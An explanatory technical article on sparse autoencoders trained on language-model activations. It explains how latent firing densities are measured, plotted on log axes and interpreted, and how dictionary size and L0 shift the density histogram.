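# Feature density distributions in sparse autoencoders and the effect of dictionary size

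## Sparse autoencoders and the density of their latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents the activity at each token as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that people can interpret the individual directions, which is rarely possible with the model's own neurons. A dictionary entry's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Some entries are active on half of all tokens and others on one in millions. A histogram of the densities is a standard check on whether training went well.

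Researchers check feature density partly because they lack better measures. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single number that could evaluate autoencoders the way test loss evaluates ordinary models, but found nothing satisfactory. They instead combined reading examples by hand, reconstruction error, toy problems with known answers, and feature density, which they rated extremely useful, though they said they did not understand much of what they saw in it.

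### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, every layer computes lists of numbers, called activation vectors, that later layers build on. Researchers can record these vectors at several places, such as the neurons of a layer's MLP (the block that processes each token separately) or the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses Google's Gemma 2 2B as the language model in its experiments. Its residual-stream vectors have 2,304 entries.

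Most entries of an activation vector don't stand for one recognisable property of the text. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Each property, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions overlap slightly. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$.

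Overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a faint false signal. Whether overlap is worthwhile despite this interference depends on how rare the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

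Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small example. Two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and they share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 is read as the first feature being present, $-1$ as the second, and 0 as neither. This reading fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error over the two features is $2p^2$. Reserving the number for one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. When $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, but only with a nonlinear readout, because the best linear one recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

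### The autoencoder

Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most one direction per dimension, so they cannot give each feature its own direction if a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. This is why researchers are interested in overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. Thousands of coefficients cannot ordinarily be recovered from 512 numbers, because infinitely many combinations fit. Recovering them becomes feasible if nearly all the coefficients are zero on any given token, so training has to encourage sparsity.

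For an activation vector $x$ and a dictionary of $n$ entries, the basic design, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The $n$ entries of $z$ are the activations of the $n$ latents, the units of the dictionary. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). To compute a latent's activation, the encoder subtracts a shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's encoder vector, and adds the latent's bias. The ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. A latent fires if its activation is positive. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's decoder vector by its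 activation, sums the products, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. The three decoder vectors were close to one another, but the encoder vectors were further apart, which helps keep each latent from firing on the others' tokens.

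Training minimises, averaged over tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. If nothing constrains the decoder, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one. A harder problem to fix is that training shrinks activations below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best, because the penalty grows with the size of an activation as well as with the number of active latents.

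Ideally, the training loss would penalise the number of active latents directly, but this number changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient. With an L1 penalty, reaching a chosen number of active latents therefore takes trial and error. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that brought the average number of active latents closest to 50.

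Two later designs control the count more directly:

- A TopK autoencoder, the design Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty at all.
- A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the count itself and get round the missing slope with an estimate of how the average loss changes as a threshold moves.

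TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents a large open collection of JumpReLU autoencoders trained on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Dictionary size, L0 and density

Three quantities describe how a trained autoencoder uses its dictionary. The dictionary size $n$, also called width, is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The density of a latent, also called its firing frequency, is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Over $T$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the density of latent $i$ is

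$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) > 0\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the latent fires on token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Here is an invented example with five latents and a text of ten tokens. The entries are activations, and a dot stands for zero.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | · | · | · | · | 1 |
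| price | · | 2.1 | · | · | · | 1 |
| rose | · | · | · | · | · | 0 |
| by | 0.4 | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| 3 | · | 1.6 | · | · | · | 1 |
| % | 0.2 | 3.0 | · | · | · | 2 |
| in | 0.7 | · | · | · | · | 1 |
| Paris | · | · | · | 4.8 | · | 1 |
| last | 0.1 | · | 1.2 | · | · | 2 |
| year | · | · | 2.5 | · | · | 1 |

Each latent's density is the fraction of tokens in its column on which it fires. Latent 1 fires on five of the ten tokens, so its density is 0.5, and the other four have densities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The size of an activation doesn't affect density, so the 0.1 on "last" counts as much as the 4.8 on "Paris". The rightmost column sums to 11 over ten tokens, which gives an L0 of 1.1. Latent 5 may be dead, meaning that it has stopped firing, or merely rare, but ten tokens are too few to tell.

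The five densities also sum to 1.1. This always holds, because summing the columns and summing the rows count the same firings. So

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i = L_0, \qquad \text{and the mean density is } \frac{L_0}{n}.$$

In an extreme case, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with only 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, so its average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, the model card for one part of the newer collection, lists dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents and recommends a target L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. For the smallest dictionaries, an L0 of 50 gives a mean density of about 0.3%, or one token in 320. A histogram shows how much density varies between latents, which the mean does not.

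### Latents and features

A latent is a unit of the autoencoder. A feature is a property that the language model is supposed to represent, and a latent may or may not capture one. Early papers used "feature" for both. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) switched to "latent" for the learned directions to distinguish them from features, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) does the same. The term "feature density" follows the older usage and means the density of a latent.

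The distinction matters when interpreting densities. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so roughly a fifth of its firings are on other text. Most of these are weak. Only 25% of tokens are Arabic script among the latent's faintest activations, compared with 98% among its strongest. The latent also misses some Arabic, including the common prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires. Its density therefore measures how often it fires, false alarms included, and is only a rough guide to how common Arabic script is. Density may be a worse guide for other latents, since the researchers picked this one because it was easy to analyse.

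The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", which they conceded is slightly circular.

For the same reason, $n$ is a setting and is little guide to how many features a model has. The first Gemma Scope collection contains more than 30 million latents across its main autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues expect many of them to overlap. Feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one, also makes features harder to count. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Larger dictionaries probably do resolve finer features of the model in some cases, since one of the three base64 latents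 responded to strings that encode ordinary text. But the training objective can favour splitting even where there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying components, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

### Why densities go on a logarithmic axis

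Densities in trained dictionaries range from about one token in two to about one in ten million. Much of this spread presumably comes from language itself, in which a few concepts are very common and a great many are very rare. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, by default makes the frequency of its $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws.

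A linear axis is poorly suited to such a wide range. Suppose a histogram divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a hundred bars of equal width. One latent in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues fires on 0.02% of tokens, mostly on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. It falls in the leftmost bar, as does a latent that fires on one token in ten million, even though the PLOS ONE latent is active 2,000 times as often. Nearly all other latents fall in or near the same bar. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% were active on more than a tenth of tokens, the usual cut-off for a "dense" latent.

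Plotting $\log_{10}\rho_i$ instead gives every factor of ten the same width. The journal latent sits at $-3.7$, the one-in-ten-million latent at $-7$, and a latent active on half of all tokens at $-0.3$. A density of zero, like that of latent 5 in the table, has no logarithm, so whoever draws the histogram has to decide separately how to handle latents that never fired.

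## How a density histogram is made and read

### From firings to bars

To make a density histogram, a researcher runs the language model on a sample of text, passes each token's activation vector through the trained encoder, and divides each latent's count of firings by the number of tokens. Before taking logarithms, the researcher usually adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every density, so that latents with a count of zero also get a place on the axis:

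$$\ell_i = \log_{10}\left(\frac{c_i}{T} + \varepsilon\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times latent $i$ fired in $T$ tokens. The last step is to sort the values $\ell_i$ into bins of equal width and draw a bar for the number of latents in each bin. With 15 million tokens and $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, some possible counts translate as follows:

| Firings | Density | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
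| 1,500,000 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4,500 | 0.0003 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00000013 | −6.9 |
| 1 | 0.000000067 | −7.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −10.0 |

Latents that never fired all get the value $\log_{10}\varepsilon$, so they form a single spike at the far left. The spike's height is the number of these latents, but its position depends only on $\varepsilon$. The empty stretch between −10 and −7.2 is also an artefact, since no count lies between zero and one. $\varepsilon$ has to be much smaller than $1/T$, or it will shift the rare latents too. If $\varepsilon$ were $10^{-6}$, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ would appear near −6 instead of −7.

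Some researchers leave the silent latents out. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) draws a smoothed curve instead of bars, and the area under the curve equals the number of latents with a rate above zero. It also counts an activation as a firing only if it exceeds the median of all positive activations in that dictionary. This stricter rule discards at least half of all firings, so the average rate is at most half the usual mean density $L_0/n$. A latent that fires regularly but always weakly disappears from the plot. These curves are therefore not comparable with ordinary density histograms.

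In either kind of plot, each latent counts once, however often it fires. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 latents with a density of 0.0001 and 100 with a density of 0.3. The 100 frequent latents make up only 1% of the histogram and are easy to overlook, but they produce 30 of the roughly 31 firings on an average token. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a very small number of latents that fire on almost all samples. Each of these adds nearly 1 to L0, about as much as a thousand latents with a density of 0.001. To see how firings are distributed across densities, a researcher would have to weight each latent by its density.

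### Sampling error and the measurement floor

The lowest density that a sample of $T$ tokens can register is $1/T$, and estimates are already poor well above this floor. If a latent with true density $\rho$ fires independently on each token, its count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho T$, and the chance that it never fires is

$$P(\text{no firings}) \approx e^{-\rho T}.$$

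A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ is expected to fire 1.5 times in 15 million tokens. It has a 22% chance of never firing, a 33% chance of firing exactly once, and a 25% chance of firing exactly twice. Of a thousand latents with this density, about 220 would therefore join the spike of silent latents, and the rest would spread over separate bars at −7.2, −6.9, −6.7 and beyond. This sampling effect alone often causes the gaps and small peaks at the left end of a histogram.

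The typical relative error of a density $\rho$ estimated from $T$ tokens is $1/\sqrt{\rho T}$. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 firings, and in a sample of 15 million tokens, only latents with densities above roughly $7 \times 10^{-6}$ are expected to fire that often. A count of zero rules out, with 95% confidence, only densities above about $3/T$, or $2 \times 10^{-7}$ here, so a latent that never fires in the sample isn't necessarily dead.

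Published samples differ a lot in size. The radiology study used 500,000 data points, and a latent that responds to an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high) fired on 159 of them. That is enough to estimate its density of 0.03% with a sampling error of about 8%. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures sparsity on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 4.1 million tokens in total. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) computes the densities of its own TopK autoencoders over 100 million tokens. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ would have a 95% chance of never firing in the first sample, a 66% chance in the second and almost no chance in the third.

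These figures are optimistic because firings are not independent. Many latents respond to a topic or a language, and they fire repeatedly in a document on that topic or in that language. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. A latent in one of the larger dictionaries fires only on text about Brexit. One long article on Brexit would add many firings to a sample that otherwise had none.

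Suppose a latent always fires in independent bursts of $m$ tokens, each within one document. The expected number of bursts is then $\rho T/m$, the chance that the latent never fires rises to $e^{-\rho T/m}$, and the relative error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. With bursts of five tokens, the latent with 1.5 expected firings has 0.3 expected bursts, and its chance of never firing rises from 22% to 74%.

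Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces the problem. For their visualisations, Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens with only ten from each context (a stretch of text that the model reads), so the sample covers ten million contexts. The same number of tokens in unbroken stretches of 1,024 would cover fewer than 100,000. *SAEBench* samples 32,000 sequences, so a topic that appears in one sequence out of 50,000 has a 53% chance of being absent from the sample, however many tokens it fills when it does appear. Shuffling the tokens, as both Bricken and colleagues and He and colleagues do for training, makes each training batch more varied but doesn't change the counts in a sample.

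### Reading the shape

Researchers learn to recognize a good histogram mostly through experience. Bricken and colleagues look at the number of features the dictionary has recovered and the density of the rarest ones.

Joseph Bloom explained more explicitly how to read the histogram in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), which accompanied twelve autoencoders of about 25,000 latents each. Latents to the right of −2 fire on more than 1 in 100 tokens, which Bloom considers too dense, though a few are probably fine, such as one that marks tokens beginning with a space. Dead latents form the spike at $\log_{10}\varepsilon$, and a tall spike suggests that the L1 penalty is too strong. In a good dictionary, most latents lie between about −5 (or −4) and −3.

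The histogram is useful because other statistics can mislead. Dense latents greatly improve reconstruction even though, in Bloom's experience, they are generally uninterpretable, and in earlier training runs they had made the summary figures look deceptively good. The penalty is also hard to set because a weaker one leaves fewer dead latents but encourages dense ones. The histogram shows both effects.

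Bloom's numbers suit dictionaries of a certain size and sparsity. Bloom says that the exact range varies with the model and the size of the autoencoder, and the right-hand peak also changes from layer to layer in Bloom's companion report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*. The mean density, which the previous section showed is $L_0/n$, gives a rough idea of how far the range can move. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) trains a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and $k = 32$, which gives a mean density of 0.0078. If all its latents fired equally often, they would all sit at −2.1, just below Bloom's threshold for "too dense", so noticeably uneven firing would push some of them above it. For a dictionary of a million latents with an L0 of 50, the mean is at −4.3, and a latent at −2 would be far more unusual.

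The text-to-speech paper evaluates its histogram by shape and reports a smooth long tail with no large group of inactive latents. It also cites the average fraction of active latents, which matches 32/4,096, as confirmation that sparsity is working properly. But a TopK autoencoder has this average by construction if the $k$ largest activations are positive, so the match is a check on the code and doesn't show how the firings are distributed.

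When training the *Llama Scope* autoencoders, He and colleagues aimed for about 10% of latents to be silent over 100,000 tokens, perhaps more in larger dictionaries, and for fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. They thought that if too many latents fired frequently, those latents would probably be uninterpretable, and that too many rare ones could mean the sparsity constraint was too strict.

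The silence target is hard to interpret because 100,000 tokens is a very short sample. A latent with a log10 density of −5, the lower edge of Bloom's healthy range, fires on average once in that many tokens and has a 37% chance of not firing at all. He and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the silent 10% of their latents includes very rare ones as well as possible training failures.

The released *Llama Scope* autoencoders with an L0 of 50 could not have missed the other target, the 2% target for latents with a density above 0.1, however badly training had gone. The densities add up to L0, so fewer than $L_0/0.1$ latents can have a density above 0.1. With an L0 of 50 the limit is 500 latents, which is 1.5% of the smaller dictionaries and 0.4% of the larger ones. The ReLU autoencoders that He and colleagues trained for comparison could miss the target, because their L0 was around 150.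 The same bound is much looser for Bloom's stricter density limit of 1 in 100. At an L0 of 71, the highest in Bloom's set, up to 29% of the latents could be too dense, so those autoencoders could fail the check.

### Density checks in 2025 and 2026

More recent tools and papers have mostly kept the checks but dropped the numerical targets. *SAEBench* includes the percentage of high-frequency latents among its additional metrics. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) tracks density to find latents that never fire or fire too often, but describes such basic metrics as insufficient for evaluating an autoencoder. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, says that the library logs sparsity and dead latents during training. The guide gives no target range for either.

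Practical instructions still include rules of thumb. The 2026 documentation for an AI agent from Nous Research lists targets for training with SAELens, including an L0 of 50 to 200 and fewer than 5% dead latents. It describes dead latents as ones that "never activate" but doesn't specify a number of tokens, so whether a dictionary meets the target depends on how many tokens are checked. The cut-off of 0.1 is also still in use, though *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses it to select latents to study and doesn't treat them as faults.

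Google's newer Gemma Scope collection was trained with a penalty on high density. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, a latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the technique that makes L0 trainable can also penalise frequency. McDougall and colleagues add a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that it prevented such latents from forming. In a histogram of these dictionaries, an empty right-hand end therefore shows that the penalty worked, and is not evidence that the language model lacks features that are active on a large share of tokens.

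### When a latent counts as dead

A latent counts as dead when it hasn't fired for a stated number of tokens, which varies widely between studies. Bricken and colleagues look back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, and the text-to-speech paper uses one million. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million node embeddings, the weather model's counterpart to token activations. The window used by He and colleagues, who call such latents "inactive", is the 100,000 tokens of the target above.

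The table shows how much window length matters for a latent that is rare but alive, with a density of $10^{-6}$. For each window, it gives the latent's expected number of firings and its chance of looking dead, assuming independent firings. The last column gives the density at which a latent has a 50% chance of looking dead, which is $\ln 2$ divided by the window length.

| Study | Window | Expected firings at $10^{-6}$ | Chance of looking dead | Even chance at a density of |
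|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | 102 | practically 0 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | 5 million | 5 | 0.7% | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | 1 million | 1 | 37% | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
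| He and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The shares of dead latents in different papers are therefore comparable only if the windows match. Suppose a tenth of a dictionary's latents have a density of $10^{-6}$ and the rest fire often. Then 9% of the dictionary is inactive by the standard of He and colleagues, but practically none of it is dead by that of Gao and colleagues.

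A longer window has drawbacks. During training, a latent that stopped firing 50 million tokens ago is dead under the 10-million-token rule but still alive under the rule of Bricken and colleagues. Latents that fire about once in ten million tokens also usually count as alive under their rule, since they fire about ten times per window on average. Bricken and colleagues regard many of these latents as dead in practice, which is one reason they look at the whole histogram as well as the number of dead latents.

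Other definitions don't specify a number of tokens. Bloom's training method treats a latent as dead after 5,000 training steps without firing, so the number of tokens depends on the batch size. *SynthSAEBench* counts latents that never fire on the evaluation set, so using a larger set can lower the count but not raise it. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for one Gemma Scope dictionary, lists a "dead latent threshold" of 15, which apparently means that a latent with fewer than 15 firings counts as dead.

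### Text, context length and special tokens

A density depends on the text as well as on the latent. Suppose a latent fires on one in a thousand tokens of medical writing and on nothing else. Its log10 density is −3 in a medical corpus and −6 in a general corpus with 0.1% medical text, even though the autoencoder and the language model are the same.

The training text also affects which latents exist. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while their examples from a general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionary include latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". A histogram of the medical dictionary would probably show much lower densities on web text than on the text used to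 train it.

Researchers don't always compute feature densities on the training text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* trains its TopK autoencoders on OpenWebText but computes their densities on C4, another collection of web pages. For the Gemma Scope autoencoders, it takes densities from the website Neuronpedia. Using different text should have little effect on which latents fire on more than a tenth of tokens, except for those close to the cut-off. It would matter more when comparing the low-density ends of two histograms.

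When the text changes, a TopK autoencoder still activates $k$ latents per token, so if some densities rise, others must fall. If each latent has a fixed threshold instead, the total density can change too. He and colleagues trained their autoencoders with TopK on documents of up to 1,024 tokens, then replaced TopK with a threshold that gives the same average L0. On documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55. This raises the mean density by 10%, which is only 0.04 on the logarithmic axis, but individual latents may move much further. Switching to a threshold can itself change densities, since a latent may be inactive under TopK only because $k$ others are stronger.

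Context length more directly affects the density of latents that respond to position. Gao and colleagues use contexts of 64 tokens, so a latent that fires only on the first token of each context would have a density of 1/64, or −1.8 on the log10 scale, which is too dense by Bloom's guide. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the same latent would have a density of 1/1,024, or −3.0, which is within the healthy range. O'Neill and colleagues drop the early positions of each context when they analyse reconstruction errors, so that position doesn't distort the results.

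Special tokens cause a similar problem. Software adds these markers to text, for instance to show where a document begins or ends, or to pad short texts to a common length. *SAEBench* ignores all three kinds in its evaluations because some autoencoders never saw them in training, and He and colleagues exclude the beginning and end markers from training. If every sequence of 128 tokens includes a beginning marker, these markers make up 0.8% of the sample, and every latent that fires on them has a density of at least 0.8%. If padding fills a fifth of the positions, every latent that fires on it has a density of at least 20% and counts as dense, even if it hardly ever fires on real text.

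## How dictionary size moves the distribution

Two autoencoders for the same layer can have very different density histograms on the same text if their dictionaries differ in size. Part of the difference arises because mean density is L0 divided by dictionary size, so a larger dictionary with the same L0 has a lower mean. The position of the peak also depends on how widely the densities spread, which L0 and dictionary size don't determine.

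### The densities add up to L0

As the first section showed, the densities of all latents sum to $L_0$, so their mean is $L_0/n$. This holds for any training method and any kind of input, including whole documents and the internals of an image generator.

Suppose 32 latents fire on each token. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024. In a dictionary of 131,072, four times as many latents share the same 32 firings, so the average latent fires on one token in 4,096. On the logarithmic axis, the mean moves left by $\log_{10}4$, or 0.60, which is 0.30 for each doubling of the dictionary.

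L0 matters as much as $n$. McDougall and colleagues trained residual-stream autoencoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, with four widths and three L0 targets. The table gives the logarithm of the mean density for each combination of width and target, assuming that each dictionary meets its L0 target and that 16k means 16,384 latents, 64k means 65,536, and so on.

| Target L0 | 16k | 64k | 256k | 1m |
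|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.21 | −3.82 | −4.42 | −5.02 |
| 50 | −2.52 | −3.12 | −3.72 | −4.32 |
| 150 | −2.04 | −2.64 | −3.24 | −3.84 |

A dictionary with a million latents and an L0 of 150 has nearly the same mean density as one with 64k latents and an L0 of 10. To see the effect of width alone, one therefore has to compare dictionaries with the same L0.

The constraint also limits how much training each latent gets. Over $T$ training tokens, the average latent fires $T L_0/n$ times. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for autoencoders on GPT-2 small. By that rule, a dictionary four times as wide trains on 2.3 times as many tokens, so its average latent fires 57% as many times. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach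 zero.

### The mean does not determine the shape

Expanding a dictionary from 32,768 to 131,072 latents while keeping $k$ at 32 lowers the mean density by a factor of four, to one in 4,096, but the shape of the distribution can change in many ways. At one extreme, four new latents replace each old one and each fires a quarter as often, so the whole histogram moves left by 0.60 on a log10 axis and keeps its shape. At the other extreme, the old latents fire exactly as before and the 98,304 additional ones never fire, so the old peak stays where it was and a tall spike of silent latents appears at the far left.

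Two papers from 2026 use the same dictionary size and sparsity, 4,096 latents with $k = 32$, and so have the same mean density of 0.78%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* reports no dead latents over a window of a million tokens. *ELROND* studies image-generating diffusion models and trains its autoencoders on 50,000 gradients for the concept "Monster". Only 2,228 of its 4,096 latents are active on at least one of these inputs. Some of the others might fire in a larger sample, but a latent that fires on none of 50,000 independent inputs probably has a density below 0.006%, more than a hundred times lower than the mean.

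Silent latents add nothing to the sum of densities, so the mean density of the live latents is $L_0/n_{\text{live}}$. In *ELROND*, increasing the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents at the same $k$ raises the number of live latents only from 1,497 to 9,228 (a later section explains why the unused share grows). The mean density over all latents falls by a factor of 32, or 1.51 on the logarithmic axis, while the mean over live latents falls by a factor of about 6, or 0.79. A histogram without silent latents would show the smaller shift.

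### Where the peak lies

Predicting the position of the peak requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose that $\log_{10}\rho$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so that the histogram is symmetric about its peak at $\mu$. The mean density is then higher than $10^{\mu}$, because a latent one unit to the right of the peak has a density $9 \times 10^{\mu}$ above that of a latent at the peak, while a latent one unit to the left is only $0.9 \times 10^{\mu}$ below it.

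The exact difference follows from a standard result. If $Y$ is Gaussian with mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$, the mean of $e^{Y}$ is $e^{a+b^2/2}$. Here $\rho = 10^{\log_{10}\rho} = e^{Y}$ with $a = \mu\ln 10$ and $b = s\ln 10$, so

$$\text{mean density} = 10^{\,\mu+\frac{\ln 10}{2}s^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $L_0/n$ and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu=\log_{10}\frac{L_0}{n}-\frac{\ln 10}{2}\,s^2\approx\log_{10}\frac{L_0}{n}-1.15\,s^2.$$

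With $k = 32$ and an illustrative spread of $s = 0.7$, the correction is 0.56. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the mean lies at −3.01 and the peak at −3.57. For 131,072 latents, the mean lies at −3.61 and the peak at −4.18. The peak moves by the same 0.60 as the mean only because $s$ is held fixed. If the spread of the smaller dictionary grew from 0.7 to 1.0, its peak would move to −4.16, almost as far as if the dictionary had quadrupled.

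Under the same assumption, with $s = 0.7$, about 21% of latents have a density above the mean, and the 5% that fire most often produce about half of all firings. A small change in the right tail can therefore move the peak noticeably.

The formula works only when the histogram has a single peak and few latents are silent. Replacing $n$ with $n_{\text{live}}$ corrects for the silent ones. Some histograms also have a second peak, made up of latents that fire very rarely, and these can be left out of the count in the same way. Even 100,000 latents with a density of $10^{-7}$ would together add only 0.01 to L0, so the latents in the main peak must account for nearly all the firings.

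### Histograms at different widths

Bricken and colleagues compared the widest range of sizes, with the largest dictionary 256 times the smallest. Larger dictionaries contained more features, including rarer ones, so they concluded that they had not yet exhausted the features in the model. Their histograms group the dictionaries by L1 coefficient, the weight on the sparsity penalty. Two dictionaries with the same coefficient can have different L0 values, so the size of any shift in these histograms reflects both L0 and the dictionary size $n$. The mean density still almost certainly fell across the full range, since L0 would have had to grow 256-fold to keep it constant.

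TopK autoencoders allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher sets L0 directly. Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that log densities were approximately Gaussian, without the second peak that Bricken and colleagues saw. The most common density fell as $n$ grew with $k$ fixed, as Gao and colleagues had expected. They also plotted each latent's average squared activation, which they call its importance, as a rough measure of how much it contributes to reconstruction. The most common importance also fell as $n$ grew, but log importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

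The peak formula assumes this near-Gaussian shape, but the bell can't keep moving left without changing shape. Gao and colleagues train with an additional loss term that pushes dead latents, those that haven't activated for 10 million tokens, to help with reconstruction. They describe a density of $10^{-7}$ as a minimum in some sense, although the extra term may be too weak to enforce it strictly. With $k = 32$ and $s = 0.7$, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents would peak at −6.28, and about 15% of the bell would lie below −7. At that size, either many latents would count as dead or the left side of the bell would have to become steeper.

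The shape also changes at the other extreme, when $k$ is a large fraction of the number of dimensions and training produces many dense latents.

*Llama Scope* offers another comparison at fixed L0, with $k = 50$ for dictionaries of both 32,768 and 131,072 latents. It reports that frequencies tend to be lower in the wider dictionaries, and also attributes this to more latents sharing a fixed number of firings. The mean density is 0.15% in the smaller dictionaries and 0.04% in the larger ones, or −2.82 and −3.42 on the logarithmic axis. The paper does not give the size of the shift, which would depend on the number of silent latents. If, for example, 10% of the smaller dictionary and 20% of the larger one were silent, the mean over live latents would fall by 0.55 on the logarithmic axis instead of 0.60.

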